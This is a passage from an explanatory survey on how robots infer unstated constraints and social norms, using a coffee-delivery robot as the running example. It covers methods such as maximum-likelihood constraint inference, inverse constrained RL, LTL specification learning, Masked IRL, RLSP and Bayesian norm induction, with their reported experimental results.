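Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, each of which bans a single state, action or feature. At every step they choose the constraint that removes the most remaining probability without ruling out a demonstration. This greedy search may miss the best combination, but they prove that two greedy choices remove at least 75 percent as much probability as the best possible pair. For longer lists, the guarantee never falls below about 63 percent.

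Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch between the distributions of predicted and observed routes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two agree. Their search stops once the best remaining constraint would lower the divergence by no more than a threshold, set to 0.1 in their main experiments. They prefer this measure to the raw probability of the demonstrations because that probability depends on the number of demonstrations.

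In the office example, every recorded trip took the carpet, so the divergence is −ln P(carpet). It starts at 1.35, falls to 0.13 with the laptop ban and reaches zero if the robot also bans the long route. That second drop, of 0.13, still exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm would forbid an acceptable route. One recorded trip by the long route would prevent this, but more carpet trips would not, because the divergence does not depend on their number. According to the model, a person who avoids only the laptop takes the long route about 12 percent of the time, so ten trips have a 72 percent chance of including at least one by that route.

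### Tests on a grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry's simulated agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid from one bottom corner to the other and lost reward for the distance they travelled. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for that goal would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. In further runs, false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted routes closely matched the demonstrated ones, but many of the inferred constraints were wrong.

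They also divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. They inferred the reward by applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to walks through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle but left some of its squares unmarked, because the squares it banned already made visits to the others unlikely. It also banned three squares where there was nothing to avoid. This is decent evidence that the idea works on human movement, but the hidden constraint was a physical object in the way, which is a less subtle case than a laptop that people could reach over but choose not to.

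A more serious restriction is that every demonstration has to obey the constraint. If twenty people take the carpet and one careless person passes over the laptop, the laptop ban has a probability of zero. A soft penalty handles such data better. A laptop penalty of about 3.9 would fit those 21 trips best, because it predicts roughly one crossing in 21.

### Constraints learned by neural networks

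A list of squares can describe the constraints in a grid, but not in the continuous space a robot arm moves through. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) replaces the list with a neural network that gives each state-action pair a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). In the paper's illustration, there are two bridges, and one has a lion on it that the simulator doesn't include. The expert takes the longer route over the free bridge, while a robot trained only on the simulator's reward takes the bridge with the lion.

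Training alternates between two steps. The robot first learns to collect as much of the known reward as it can under the current constraint network. The network is then adjusted so that scores rise for what the expert did and fall for what the robot did. If the robot keeps taking a shortcut that the expert avoids, the shortcut's score drops until the robot has to go another way. An extra term in the training objective pushes all scores towards 1, which, like the stopping rule, favours few constraints.

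Anwar and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, including a four-legged one whose state is described by 113 numbers. Running backwards was easier for this robot, but the experts never went beyond a hidden boundary behind the start. The robot reached expert-level performance with the constraint learned by their method, and also with one learned by a rival method that adapts a well-known imitation technique. The team then gave the learned constraints to other robots, one with two disabled legs and one with a different body and task, and only the constraints from their own method still led to expert-level performance. The rival method's constraints kept the new robots out of the forbidden area but banned so much else that the robots did their tasks badly, which shows that a constraint can reproduce the demonstrated behavior and still be far too broad.

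Later tests gave mixed results. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared four methods on five simulated robots and on a driving task built from recordings of German highways. Their version of Anwar and colleagues' approach broke the hidden constraint in 0 to 88 percent of test runs, depending on the task. Their own method, which is more cautious because it learns a distribution over possible constraints, broke it in 0 to 59 percent. No method was best on every task. On the highway task, the method with the fewest violations also drove much worse.

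Liu and colleagues also tested the methods with violations in 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations. The methods broke the constraint more often as the share rose, though the one based on Anwar and colleagues' work performed best until the share reached 80 percent. So the neural versions tolerate some careless demonstrators, unlike the original algorithm. All the demonstrations in this benchmark came from artificial agents trained on known constraints, because nobody knows the exact constraints human drivers follow and so nobody could score the constraints an algorithm infers from their driving.

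### Several explanations for the same behaviour

A person may take a detour even when the shortcut isn't forbidden. Suppose the laptop route is allowed, but she likes walking on carpet. If the carpet is worth 3 extra points to her, the carpet route has a probability of 0.88, the same as under the laptop ban. The two explanations fit the recording equally well. In an office without carpet, however, a robot that inferred the ban would avoid the laptop, while one that inferred the preference would pass over it.

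This is the identifiability problem, in which many pairs of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry avoid it by taking the reward as known, which excludes the carpet explanation. If their reward omits something the demonstrator cares about, the algorithm may infer a constraint from what is only her preference. More varied recordings can help. A trip by the long route has a probability of 0.12 under the laptop ban and about 0.006 under the liking for carpet, so one such trip favours the ban by a factor of 20.

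Even when the reward is known, demonstrations don't fully determine the size and shape of a constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows three different forbidden regions that each explain the same detours. The usual remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that accounts for the behaviour. One method in the survey does nearly the opposite, treating a policy as unsafe unless it amounts to a mixture of the demonstrated ones. That method doesn't require a known reward, but it can perform badly on new tasks because it allows the robot to do little that people haven't already demonstrated.

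Demonstrations may also not show whether a constraint is hard or soft. With a penalty of 10 for the laptop route, the model predicts one crossing in about 9,200 trips. An observer would need thousands of recordings to distinguish this penalty from an absolute ban.

The difference between a ban and a penalty matters once the robot works somewhere with a longer detour. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, an expert always takes a path that earns 9 over a shorter one that earns 10. A ban on the shorter path explains this, and so does a penalty of, say, 1.5. But if the longer path earns only 8 in another environment, only a robot with the ban still takes it. The expert's original choices don't show how strongly she objected to the shorter path, so they can't settle which explanation is right. The coffee robot would need to see someone accept or refuse a very long detour to learn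 how much protecting the laptop is worth.

Some methods try to infer the reward and the constraint together. The survey warns that this adds to the ambiguity, so these methods need other assumptions. In one method, the researcher picks the features that belong to the task, such as distance. The method then attributes as much of the behaviour as possible to those features and treats the rest as the constraint. It can separate a preference for carpet from a rule about laptops, but only if the researcher thinks to include that preference in the task.

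When demonstrators have different tastes, a rule that all of them obey is harder to explain as a personal preference. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, sort unlabelled demonstrations into groups, learn separate reward weights for each group, and look for constraints shared by all. In their grid world, one kind of expert prefers grass and another prefers rocks, and neither may enter water. From ten trips by each kind of expert, the method recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless tiles that no expert had visited as forbidden.

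On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 for a version of the maximum likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural one. Most of this improvement probably comes from something other than separating the experts into groups, perhaps from learning reward weights at all. In an additional test by Shah and colleagues, the error was also 0.027 with all the experts in a single group and 0.023 with two groups, a small difference given how much results varied between runs.

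### Learning a formula from traces

A robot that plans from an LTL formula needs the constraint written in LTL. A standard approach is to collect traces that someone has labelled good or bad, then search for the smallest formula that accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. Smaller formulas are easier to read and less likely to overfit.

With only good traces, this search has little basis for choosing between formulas. A detour to the desk satisfies F desk, and it also satisfies "not laptop", which without the G concerns only the first moment of the trip. Adding a bad trace that crosses the laptop on its way to the desk makes G not laptop one of the smallest formulas that separate the two. But someone has to record or imagine the bad trip and label it, and a user who forgot about the laptop is unlikely to do that. Scobee and Sastry's method doesn't need such labels because the known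 reward already predicts the shortcut that people avoided. Scobee and Sastry also cite 2018 work by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who used the same model of human choice to calculate the probability that a demonstrator is trying to satisfy a given logical specification.

Real traces also contain errors. A camera might briefly report that the mug was above the laptop when the mug was beside it, and a learner that treats the recording as correct would then have to reject G not laptop or treat the whole trace as mislabelled. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, July 2026) presents a method that allows for such errors. For each recorded trace, the method lists all the traces that differ from the recording in at most k values. An eight-step trace with two propositions has 17 such candidates if one value may be wrong and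 137 if two may be.

The learned formula must agree with at least one candidate from each list, apart from a permitted share of failures. With k = 1, the faulty camera reading no longer counts against G not laptop, because the clean detour is on the list. A real crossing that lasted one step would not count against it either, so k should reflect how unreliable the sensors are.

Fahim and colleagues tested the method on six common patterns with corrupted traces. By their count, it recovered part of the temporal structure in five cases, but it got none of the six formulas exactly right. For the pattern G not x₀, which has the same form as G not laptop, it returned "not x₀". A coffee robot following that formula would have to keep the mug away from the laptop only at the very start. An older method that doesn't allow for errors did worse on this pattern, returning "always x₀", the opposite of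 the true formula.

In a second test, the correct rule was that an air conditioner must switch on one step after a room is both hot and occupied. In three of four runs, the new method learned that the room is occupied whenever the air conditioner is on, which reverses the implication and omits the temperature condition. Users can improve the results by naming propositions that the formula must contain. This helps an engineer who knows which signals matter, but not someone who overlooked the laptop, because they would not name it.

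### Completing "Stay away"

Sometimes a user says to avoid something but doesn't say what. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, November 2025) combines such incomplete instructions with demonstrations. A robot arm delivers a coffee mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. The user guides the arm through a delivery and says, "Stay away." The words don't identify the object, and the movement alone could mean that the user wants the arm to keep away from the laptop, stay close to the person, or just follow a curved path.

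The system first computes the shortest path between the endpoints of the user's demonstration. It then gives a language model, GPT-5, both paths as lists of numbers, along with the instruction and a description of the scene. The model has to complete the instruction so that it explains how the demonstration differs from the shortest path. If the user's path bends away from the laptop, the completed instruction should be "Stay away from the laptop". When several completions fit, the system keeps all of them. Scobee and Sastry also compare demonstrations with the shortest path, but this system uses a language model to reason about the difference, without computing explicit probabilities for the routes.

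Another model, GPT-4o, then marks which parts of the scene description matter for the completed instruction. The description is 19 numbers that give the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the objects and the person. GPT-4o outputs a relevance mask, a list of 19 ones and zeros. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has ones for the positions of the hand and the laptop and zeros for everything else.

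The system then trains a neural network to predict the reward of each state from the state and the instruction. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

J(θ) = L_IRL(θ) + λ L_mask(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and λ sets the balance between the two. The first loss is small when the demonstrations score well compared with other paths. The second, the masking loss, adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the predicted reward:

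L_mask(θ) = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|

The sums run over the states s of a demonstration and over the 19 numbers j, and mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant. Suppose the network has learned a weight of 0.4 on the person's position because the person happened to stand near the laptop in every recording. The noise lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5, so in a simple linear reward it changes the prediction by 0.2 on average. Training can remove the resulting loss by shrinking the weight to zero. Weights on the laptop's position add nothing to the loss, because its mask values are 1.

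Hwang and colleagues also tested a simpler design that deletes the irrelevant numbers. They found it fragile, because a single wrong zero in the mask hides information the network needs. The masking loss keeps the numbers available, so the demonstrations can outweigh a mistaken mask.

#### The experiments

In simulation, a preference consisted of a weight of +1, −1 or 0 for each of five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Excluding the all-zero case, this gives 242 preferences. The team trained on 40 of them, fine-tuned on 30 others, and tested with new arrangements of the objects. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. The main baseline gave the network the instruction as input but used no masks.

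Hwang and colleagues report that Masked IRL did up to 15 percent better than earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations, using up to 4.7 times less data. Elsewhere they say the baseline needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average, so the typical saving isn't entirely clear. Deleting the irrelevant numbers required up to 33 percent more demonstrations than using the masking loss.

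The test of incomplete instructions used six preferences that each involved one object. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out the relation ("Table"). GPT-5 included the right completion among its answers 76.4 percent of the time. It gave 1.12 answers on average, so it rarely succeeded by listing every possibility. Completing the instructions also raised the masks' precision, the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant, from 53 to 71 percent. Precision was 79 percent for instructions that were clear from the start.

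On preferences not used in training, Masked IRL with completed instructions picked the better path 21.4 percent more often than the baseline with the original instructions. This figure is somewhat inflated because the team ran the completion step five times and trained on the most accurate round, which a deployed robot would not be able to identify.

The team also recorded 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, with two experts guiding it by hand according to 50 preferences. Each learned reward was then used to choose a path from the recorded set. The gap in reward between the chosen path and the best available one was 44.8 percent smaller with Masked IRL than with the baseline. With perfect masks in place of the language model's, the gap was 59.4 percent smaller than the baseline's, so errors in the language model's masks still hurt performance.

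In these experiments, the user has already said "Stay away" or named an object, and the language model's prompt lists the table, the laptop and the person as the candidates. If the user says nothing about keeping away and the desk holds thirty objects, a path that bends around the laptop probably also bends around several other things. The experiments don't cover that case, which is closer to the original coffee command.

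### Rules that the demonstrations never tested

A demonstration tells us about a constraint only if the constraint affected what the person did. If the laptop in the three-route office were in a far corner, so that the route over it was worth −8 instead of −2, people would hardly ever go that way, with or without a ban. Each carpet trip would then multiply the evidence for the ban by only about 1.006, and it would take about 200 such trips to provide as much evidence as one trip in the original office. The missed diagonal move in Scobee and Sastry's grid is another example.

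Collecting more ordinary deliveries won't fix this. Someone has to put a laptop where it blocks the short route and record what people do, much as a designer has to test a reward in an environment where it might fail. This may be impractical when a mistake would be dangerous or expensive. The robot may then have to rely on other evidence, such as how people have left a room or the norms they share.

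Demonstrations can also show that people avoid something without showing what it is. If the laptop stays on the same table in every recording, a ban on passing over that table and a ban on passing over laptops explain the detours equally well. The two rules require different paths once someone moves the laptop. A hundred trips with full mugs also don't show whether the rule applies to empty ones. The robot can learn that the liquid matters only if it also has recordings of people carrying empty mugs straight over the laptop.

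Finally, the model of human choice assumes that the demonstrator knew about the shorter route. A new employee who takes the route over the carpet because she hasn't noticed the gap beside the laptop produces the same demonstration as a colleague who takes it to protect the laptop.

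## What can the surroundings and other people's conduct reveal?

A robot that starts work in an empty office has nobody to watch, but it can learn from the state of the office. If people have carried full mugs past a laptop for weeks and the laptop is still dry, they have probably been careful with it. Shah and colleagues, who gave the example of the vase on the way to the purple door, turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP).

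### What a dry laptop is evidence of

RLSP observes only the present state, s₀. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the same place for some number of steps, and that she favours actions with a higher reward without always choosing the best one. Many histories could have ended in s₀, and the probability of s₀ under reward weights θ is the sum of their probabilities:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

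The algorithm searches for the weights that make the present state most likely, with a prior that favours small weights. Starting from a guess, it treats each possible history as a demonstration and computes how inverse reinforcement learning would adjust the weights to fit it. It then averages these adjustments, giving more influence to histories that are more probable under the current guess, and repeats the process with the new weights.

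In the coffee example, suppose a trip to the desk is worth −2 over the laptop and −5 around it, and one crossing in twenty ends in a spill that ruins the laptop. People who don't mind crossing will do so on about 95 percent of trips, while people with a penalty of 10 for crossing almost never will. The probability that the laptop is still dry after 20 trips is 0.38 for the first group and 0.999 for the second. If a robot initially thinks there is a 40 percent chance that people have the penalty, finding the laptop dry after 20 trips raises its estimate to 64 percent. Finding it dry after 100 trips raises the estimate to 99 percent.

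The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much people have moved around the laptop without damaging it and how often carelessness would have caused visible damage. The robot can learn very little from an intact carpet, because people could have walked on it all day without changing how it looks.

### Comparison with penalties for change

A simpler way to protect things nobody mentioned is to penalise change. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two such penalties. The deviation penalty grows with the distance between the features of a state and those of s₀:

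R(s) = stated reward − λ‖f(s) − f(s₀)‖

The reachability penalty applies when the robot makes other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase incurs this penalty because the robot can no longer reach any state where the vase is intact.

The team built five small grid worlds, one in two versions, and gave the robot a stated reward that usually left out part of the true reward. The next table shows which robots did what Alice wanted.

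| Environment | Stated reward only | With deviation penalty | With reachability penalty | With RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train that breaks underfoot | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to pick, no stated task | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, stated reward includes the train | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
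| Batteries, stated reward omits the train | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The toy train moves along a track on its own. The deviation penalty counts this movement as a change, so the robot immediately breaks the train to keep it in place. The reachability penalty avoids this mistake because the train would also have moved if the robot had done nothing. RLSP gives the train's position no weight, since a preference for any particular position wouldn't help explain the present state.

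In the apple world, a robot using RLSP picks apples because Alice has already put two in the basket. The penalties can only discourage actions, so they give the robot no reason to pick apples.

The battery worlds are the best argument for considering the past. A train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery. There were two batteries at the start, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is running. In all the likely histories, Alice put the other battery into the train. RLSP infers that she wants the train to run and doesn't mind using up batteries, so its robot delivers the last battery even when the stated reward covers only a door. Both penalties count the loss of a battery as damage because they don't depend on how the first one disappeared.

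RLSP's inferred reward isn't quite right, though. It includes a dislike of batteries, which explains the missing battery almost as well as a desire for a running train. This does no harm here, but a robot that could throw batteries away might do so.

In the last environment, Alice starts in a corner and walks to her goal by a route far from the vase. The vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP gives it a weight near zero, and the robot breaks it on the way to a different goal.

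RLSP protects this vase if it doesn't know where Alice started. It then also considers histories in which she started at the purple door. From there, the shortest way to her goal runs through the vase, so RLSP takes the intact vase as evidence that she went around it. The robot reaches the right conclusion for a false reason, since Alice never had a chance to break the vase.

RLSP also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, the robot remains unsure about most of her preferences. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase still intact after 100 steps is even stronger evidence that Alice was being careful. But it becomes worse at inferring tasks, because someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want apples very much.

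### Simulating the past backwards

The original algorithm needs hand-made features and a world small enough that it can consider every state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this with neural networks. One network learns features by compressing states and reconstructing them. Two others learn to predict which action led to a state and what the state was before that action.

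The method, Deep RLSP, simulates several steps backwards from the present. From the point it reaches, it then simulates forwards, with a person who acts on the current guess at the reward. The weights change in proportion to the difference between the two:

change in θ ∝ (feature totals going backwards) − (feature totals going forwards)

Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. The vase breaks in the forward simulations but is intact in the backward ones, which have to end in the state the robot observed. The update therefore raises the reward for an intact vase. Deep RLSP doesn't need to list every history, but it still needs a simulator to train the networks and correct their errors.

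When Deep RLSP used hand-made features, as the original algorithm did, it succeeded in every grid world where that algorithm had. Lindner and colleagues also tested it with learned features on simulated robots. From ten snapshots of an expert "cheetah" running backwards, it learned a reward that led to a score of 7,917, against the expert's 13,361. A cruder method, which rewards states that resemble the snapshots, scored 12,829. However, the cruder method failed almost completely at balancing a pendulum, scoring 3 out of 1,000 to Deep RLSP's 335. It also couldn't reproduce a cheetah balancing on one leg, which Deep RLSP learned fairly well from a single snapshot. Reasoning about the past therefore helps with some tasks but is unnecessary for others.

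In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot has to put new objects away in a room that may already be partly arranged. Without asking the user, it infers their preferences from the objects already in place and from earlier observations of them arranging things. The inference is hardest when the user would accept several places for the same object.

Lindner and colleagues point out a more basic limitation, which is that their model attributes the state of the world to one person. In most offices, many people shape that state and have to adapt to one another, so their conduct is evidence about norms as well as individual preferences.

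### Why it helps to watch several people

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) proposes that people work out unfamiliar norms by relying on the fact that a norm applies to everyone in a setting, whereas desires differ from person to person. A Bayesian model that treats norms as shared constraints predicted people's inferences very well in two scenarios.

Detours by several people are stronger evidence of a norm than repeated detours by one person, who may well have a private reason. Suppose that without a norm, one person in five has a private reason to avoid the laptop route and always goes around, while everyone else goes around on 5 percent of trips. With a norm, everyone always goes around. Five detours by one person are then only about 5 times as probable with the norm as without it, while one detour by each of five people is about 1,250 times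 as probable.

### Norms as formulas

A robot could store what it learns from other people as a reward, but Scheutz and Little argue against this where people expect explanations. Someone who breaks a norm has to justify doing so by referring to norms, which a robot that has learned only a reward cannot do.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead infer norms from behaviour as LTL formulas. They define the violation cost of a trace as the smallest number of steps one must delete for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Without that discount, the trip with two steps above the laptop has a violation cost of 2 under G not laptop, and the detour has a violation cost of 0.

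The observed behaviour violates a good formula only slightly, while random behaviour in the same environment violates it heavily. This comparison excludes formulas that are always true, because random behaviour cannot violate them either. Shorter formulas are also preferable, so the algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and keeps those that no other candidate beats on both fit and length.

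In the first test, an agent tried to keep a "good" state true at all times, but each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success. When the algorithm considered only the states that occurred, 18 of 20 runs returned a formula that nothing can satisfy. When it also considered the agent's choice of actions, all 20 runs found the right formula. This matters for norms because people often fail at what they are trying to do. A colleague who walks around the laptop but trips and spills coffee on it was still following the rule.

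The second test used a vacuum-cleaning robot in a world with 77 states. The algorithm never recovered the exact formula behind the demonstrations, but every run found a simpler one, "the room is always clean", that leads to the same behaviour. The version that considers actions took about nine hours on average.

Random behaviour is a rather weak baseline for the coffee robot. Someone walking to the desk stays out of the supply cupboard, but a random wanderer would sometimes enter it, so the rule "never enter the cupboard" would score well too. Scobee and Sastry's method is less prone to this error because it compares people with someone who is trying to reach the desk.

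When norms conflict, their relative importance matters. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the norms are known and infer a weight for each. They tested this on a 3-by-3 grid with a good cell in one corner and a bad cell between it and the start. The best route depends on the ratio between the importance of avoiding the bad cell and that of being in the good one. If the ratio is below about 1.8, the best route goes straight through the bad cell. Between 1.8 and 9.5, it goes through the centre, and between 9.5 and 14, it goes along the far side. Above 14, the agent gives up on the good cell.

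Given ten short episodes from each of these four ranges, the algorithm identified the right range every time, but not the exact weights. When the true weights were equal, it estimated 0.67 and 0.33. Behaviour changes only when a weight crosses a threshold, so the algorithm can't infer exact weights from it. The computing time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the method impractical on real systems.

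### Norms that depend on the place

A formula such as G not laptop applies everywhere, but many norms hold only in certain places. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle write a norm as an action that is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a given context, and attach an interval to it. The lower bound measures the evidence for the norm, and the upper bound is 1 minus the evidence against it. Complete ignorance is [0, 1] and a lot of evenly mixed evidence gives a narrow interval around 0.5, whereas a single probability of 0.5 could mean either.

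Each new observation moves both ends of the interval towards 1 or both towards 0. If new evidence has a weight of 0.1, seeing one person treat talking as permitted changes the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1]. Seeing a second person treat talking as not permitted then changes the interval to [0.09, 0.9].

The team showed people pictures of everyday scenes. One hundred participants listed what people may, must or must not do in each scene, and 360 others judged the most common answers. Of the actions most often named as required in a scene, 95 percent were unique to that scene, as were 84 percent of those most often named as permitted. A robot that learned norms without their contexts would often apply them in the wrong place.

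Sarathy and colleagues then fed these judgements to two simulated agents moving from a library into a boardroom. Talking was considered permissible in the library by 42 percent of participants and in the boardroom by all of them. The agent that always knew where it was ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library. The other agent was unsure of its location near the door, so it counted some of the boardroom evidence towards the library. It ended with [0.57, 0.78], which made it more certain but less accurate than the first agent. A coffee robot that confuses a kitchen counter with a desk could make the same mistake.

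These agents learned from direct answers to a question about norms, which are much clearer evidence than conduct. If the method were applied to conduct, it would count a quiet person in a library as endorsing a rule of silence, though she may just have nothing to say.

### Learning the rules of a group

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) studies a newcomer who joins a group with established rules. (A Markov game is an MDP with several agents.) The paper represents a prohibition as a type of action and a result it must not have. For the coffee robot, the action is moving the mug and the forbidden result is a mug above a laptop. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. In the paper's environment, a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent polluted.

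The newcomer assumes that everyone else knows the norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. It updates its belief in each possible norm ν with Bayes' rule:

new belief in ν ∝ P(observed actions | ν) × old belief in ν

To find the probability of the actions, the newcomer plans from the other agents' point of view as if ν were the only norm, and assumes that they usually choose the actions with the highest value. If someone walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, a rule against taking them becomes more probable, because a person acting only out of self-interest would be expected to take them.

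In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, and had to identify those norms among 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error needed millions. By the end, it had accepted 83 percent of the group's norms on average. But only 32 percent of the rules it accepted were actually the group's norms, and that share was 6 percent when the group had a single norm.

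Some of the false rules overlapped with true ones, and the newcomer couldn't tell them apart because it evaluated each rule separately. Others came from what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent polluted. Nobody ever moved under those conditions, but only because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty.

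The newcomer also made the opposite mistake. Farmers were obliged to pay cleaners in apples, but often failed because they had to chase them around the map. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this obligation a probability of only 0.4.

In another experiment, three learners started without any established norms, tried out possible rules and watched one another. They came to agree on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose. Something similar could happen among office robots. If one avoids a corridor for no good reason, the others may take that as evidence of a rule, and their avoidance then makes the rule look well established.

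### When a regularity is not a norm

The calculation with five people is valid only if their private reasons for going around are independent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the floor beside the laptop is slippery, in which case everyone goes around whether or not there is a norm. Seeing all five people go around is then only about 5 times as probable with the norm as without it, and watching fifty people wouldn't raise that figure. Shared habits have the same effect. For example, everyone may go around because a filing cabinet used to block the direct route and nobody has noticed that it is gone.

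One way to rule out convenience is to look for people who comply even when it is inconvenient. In the models of choice used here, each additional step of detour makes an unforced detour up to 2.7 times less likely. If people go around a laptop when they are in a hurry and the direct route is dry, convenience is a poor explanation. They may still share a mistaken belief or be acting under coercion, since people also take long detours if a manager will punish them otherwise.

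Sanctions are more specific evidence. Suppose people object to half of all crossings if there is a norm, but to one in fifty if the floor is just slippery. A single objection then multiplies the odds of a norm by 25, as long as the robot can tell an objection ("Not over the laptop!") from a warning ("Careful, it's wet"). But sanctions appear only when someone breaks the rule, which may rarely happen in an office where people follow it.

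*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models use this kind of evidence. The model spends 200 steps as a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine other agents. A hidden norm might forbid one of the exits or require a zigzag queue, and anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everybody can see. At least one of the other agents always breaks the norm, so the model has something to learn from. It then has to complete new tasks without ever breaking the norm, in layouts where the shortest route always does.

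Among seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best succeeded in 55.3 percent of the tests. The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from what others did or from the sanctions others received. Additional training barely improved this. In an office, such a robot might have to carry coffee over the laptop and be told off before it learned the rule, and that first mistake could be expensive.

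The 50 norms in this test are arbitrary so that the models can't rely on what they already know. The result therefore matters less for laptops, which models have read a lot about, than for local customs such as keeping mugs off one particular table.

Sanctions don't show whether a rule is coerced either. Li and colleagues define a norm by the public sanctions behind it, so a rule that only a manager wants would count as a norm if the manager enforced it publicly. It might help to observe who objects when someone breaks the rule. If colleagues with no authority over one another object, they probably expect each other to follow it, which is closer to what people usually mean by a norm.

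Explicit teaching is the most direct evidence of a norm. Someone may tell a new employee, "We don't carry drinks over the computers here", or put up a sign. Sarathy and colleagues designed their method to accept signs, speech and conduct as evidence and to weight each source differently. Teaching and conduct can still disagree. In the researchers' example, people in a library talk loudly despite a sign forbidding it, and the robot has to decide which source to trust.

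An AI system also has to work out whom a norm applies to and whether it still holds. *Rational learners and parochial norms* suggests that people infer a norm's scope from the available evidence, rather than assuming that whatever a group does is a rule for that group. For machines, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods that look for sub-communities by clustering behaviour, and others that adjust to changing norms without relearning everything.

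### States that nobody wanted

The state of a room can also mislead a robot. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that concluded Bob likes the mess might preserve it or add to it. Similarly, coffee stains on a desk may mean that people don't mind spills, or that they spilled coffee despite being careful and hadn't had time to clean it up.

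In principle, RLSP can handle this. If the model includes Bob's other work and the effort of cleaning, a messy room is likely even if he would prefer a clean one, so the mess is only weak evidence about what he wants. But the robot needs to know how busy Bob was, which the room doesn't show. A state can also hide mistakes. If someone ruined the laptop last month and the company replaced it, the robot sees a dry laptop and wrongly infers that people were careful with it.

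People also value some things they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. RLSP wouldn't infer that people value it, since no human action explains why it is there.

Like inverse reward design, these methods can find only conditions that the robot can represent. The original RLSP needs a feature for the vase, Kasenberg and Scheutz's method needs a list of propositions, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer needs a list of candidate rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a large language model could supply the newcomer's starting probabilities for norms.

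## How do language models supply commonsense constraints?

A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it about how people cook, clean and work. A robot can therefore query one about whether to carry a full mug over a laptop, without first collecting any data from the user. This helps where other methods lack information. Inverse reward design, for example, doesn't determine the reward weight for laptops, so the robot's behavior around them depends on its prior. A language model can supply a prior that treats laptops differently from coasters. But its answers reflect what people usually want, and a particular user may want something else.

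### From missing words to missing conditions

Early work used language models to fill in words missing from instructions. In *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a person tells a robot, "Pour me some water", with scissors, a plate, some peppers and a cup on the table. The system parses the sentence into a verb and its roles, which leaves the destination empty. It tries each nearby object in that role and picks the one that makes the phrase most probable under a small language model trained on cooking texts. This assumes that people leave out what is obvious to the listener, so the most likely completion is probably what they meant. Given one sensible object and five implausible ones, the system chose correctly 70 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a method that counts how often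 words occur together.

The coffee command has no empty role, because it names both the thing to bring and the destination. More recent systems ask about conditions directly, usually in four steps:

1. A vision system lists the objects around the robot, such as a desk, a laptop and some coasters.
2. The robot asks a language model which conditions matter for this task, for example whether a full mug may pass above each object.
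3. A program turns the answers into formal constraints, such as a forbidden region above the laptop.
4. A planner or safety filter checks each motion against the constraints before the robot carries it out.

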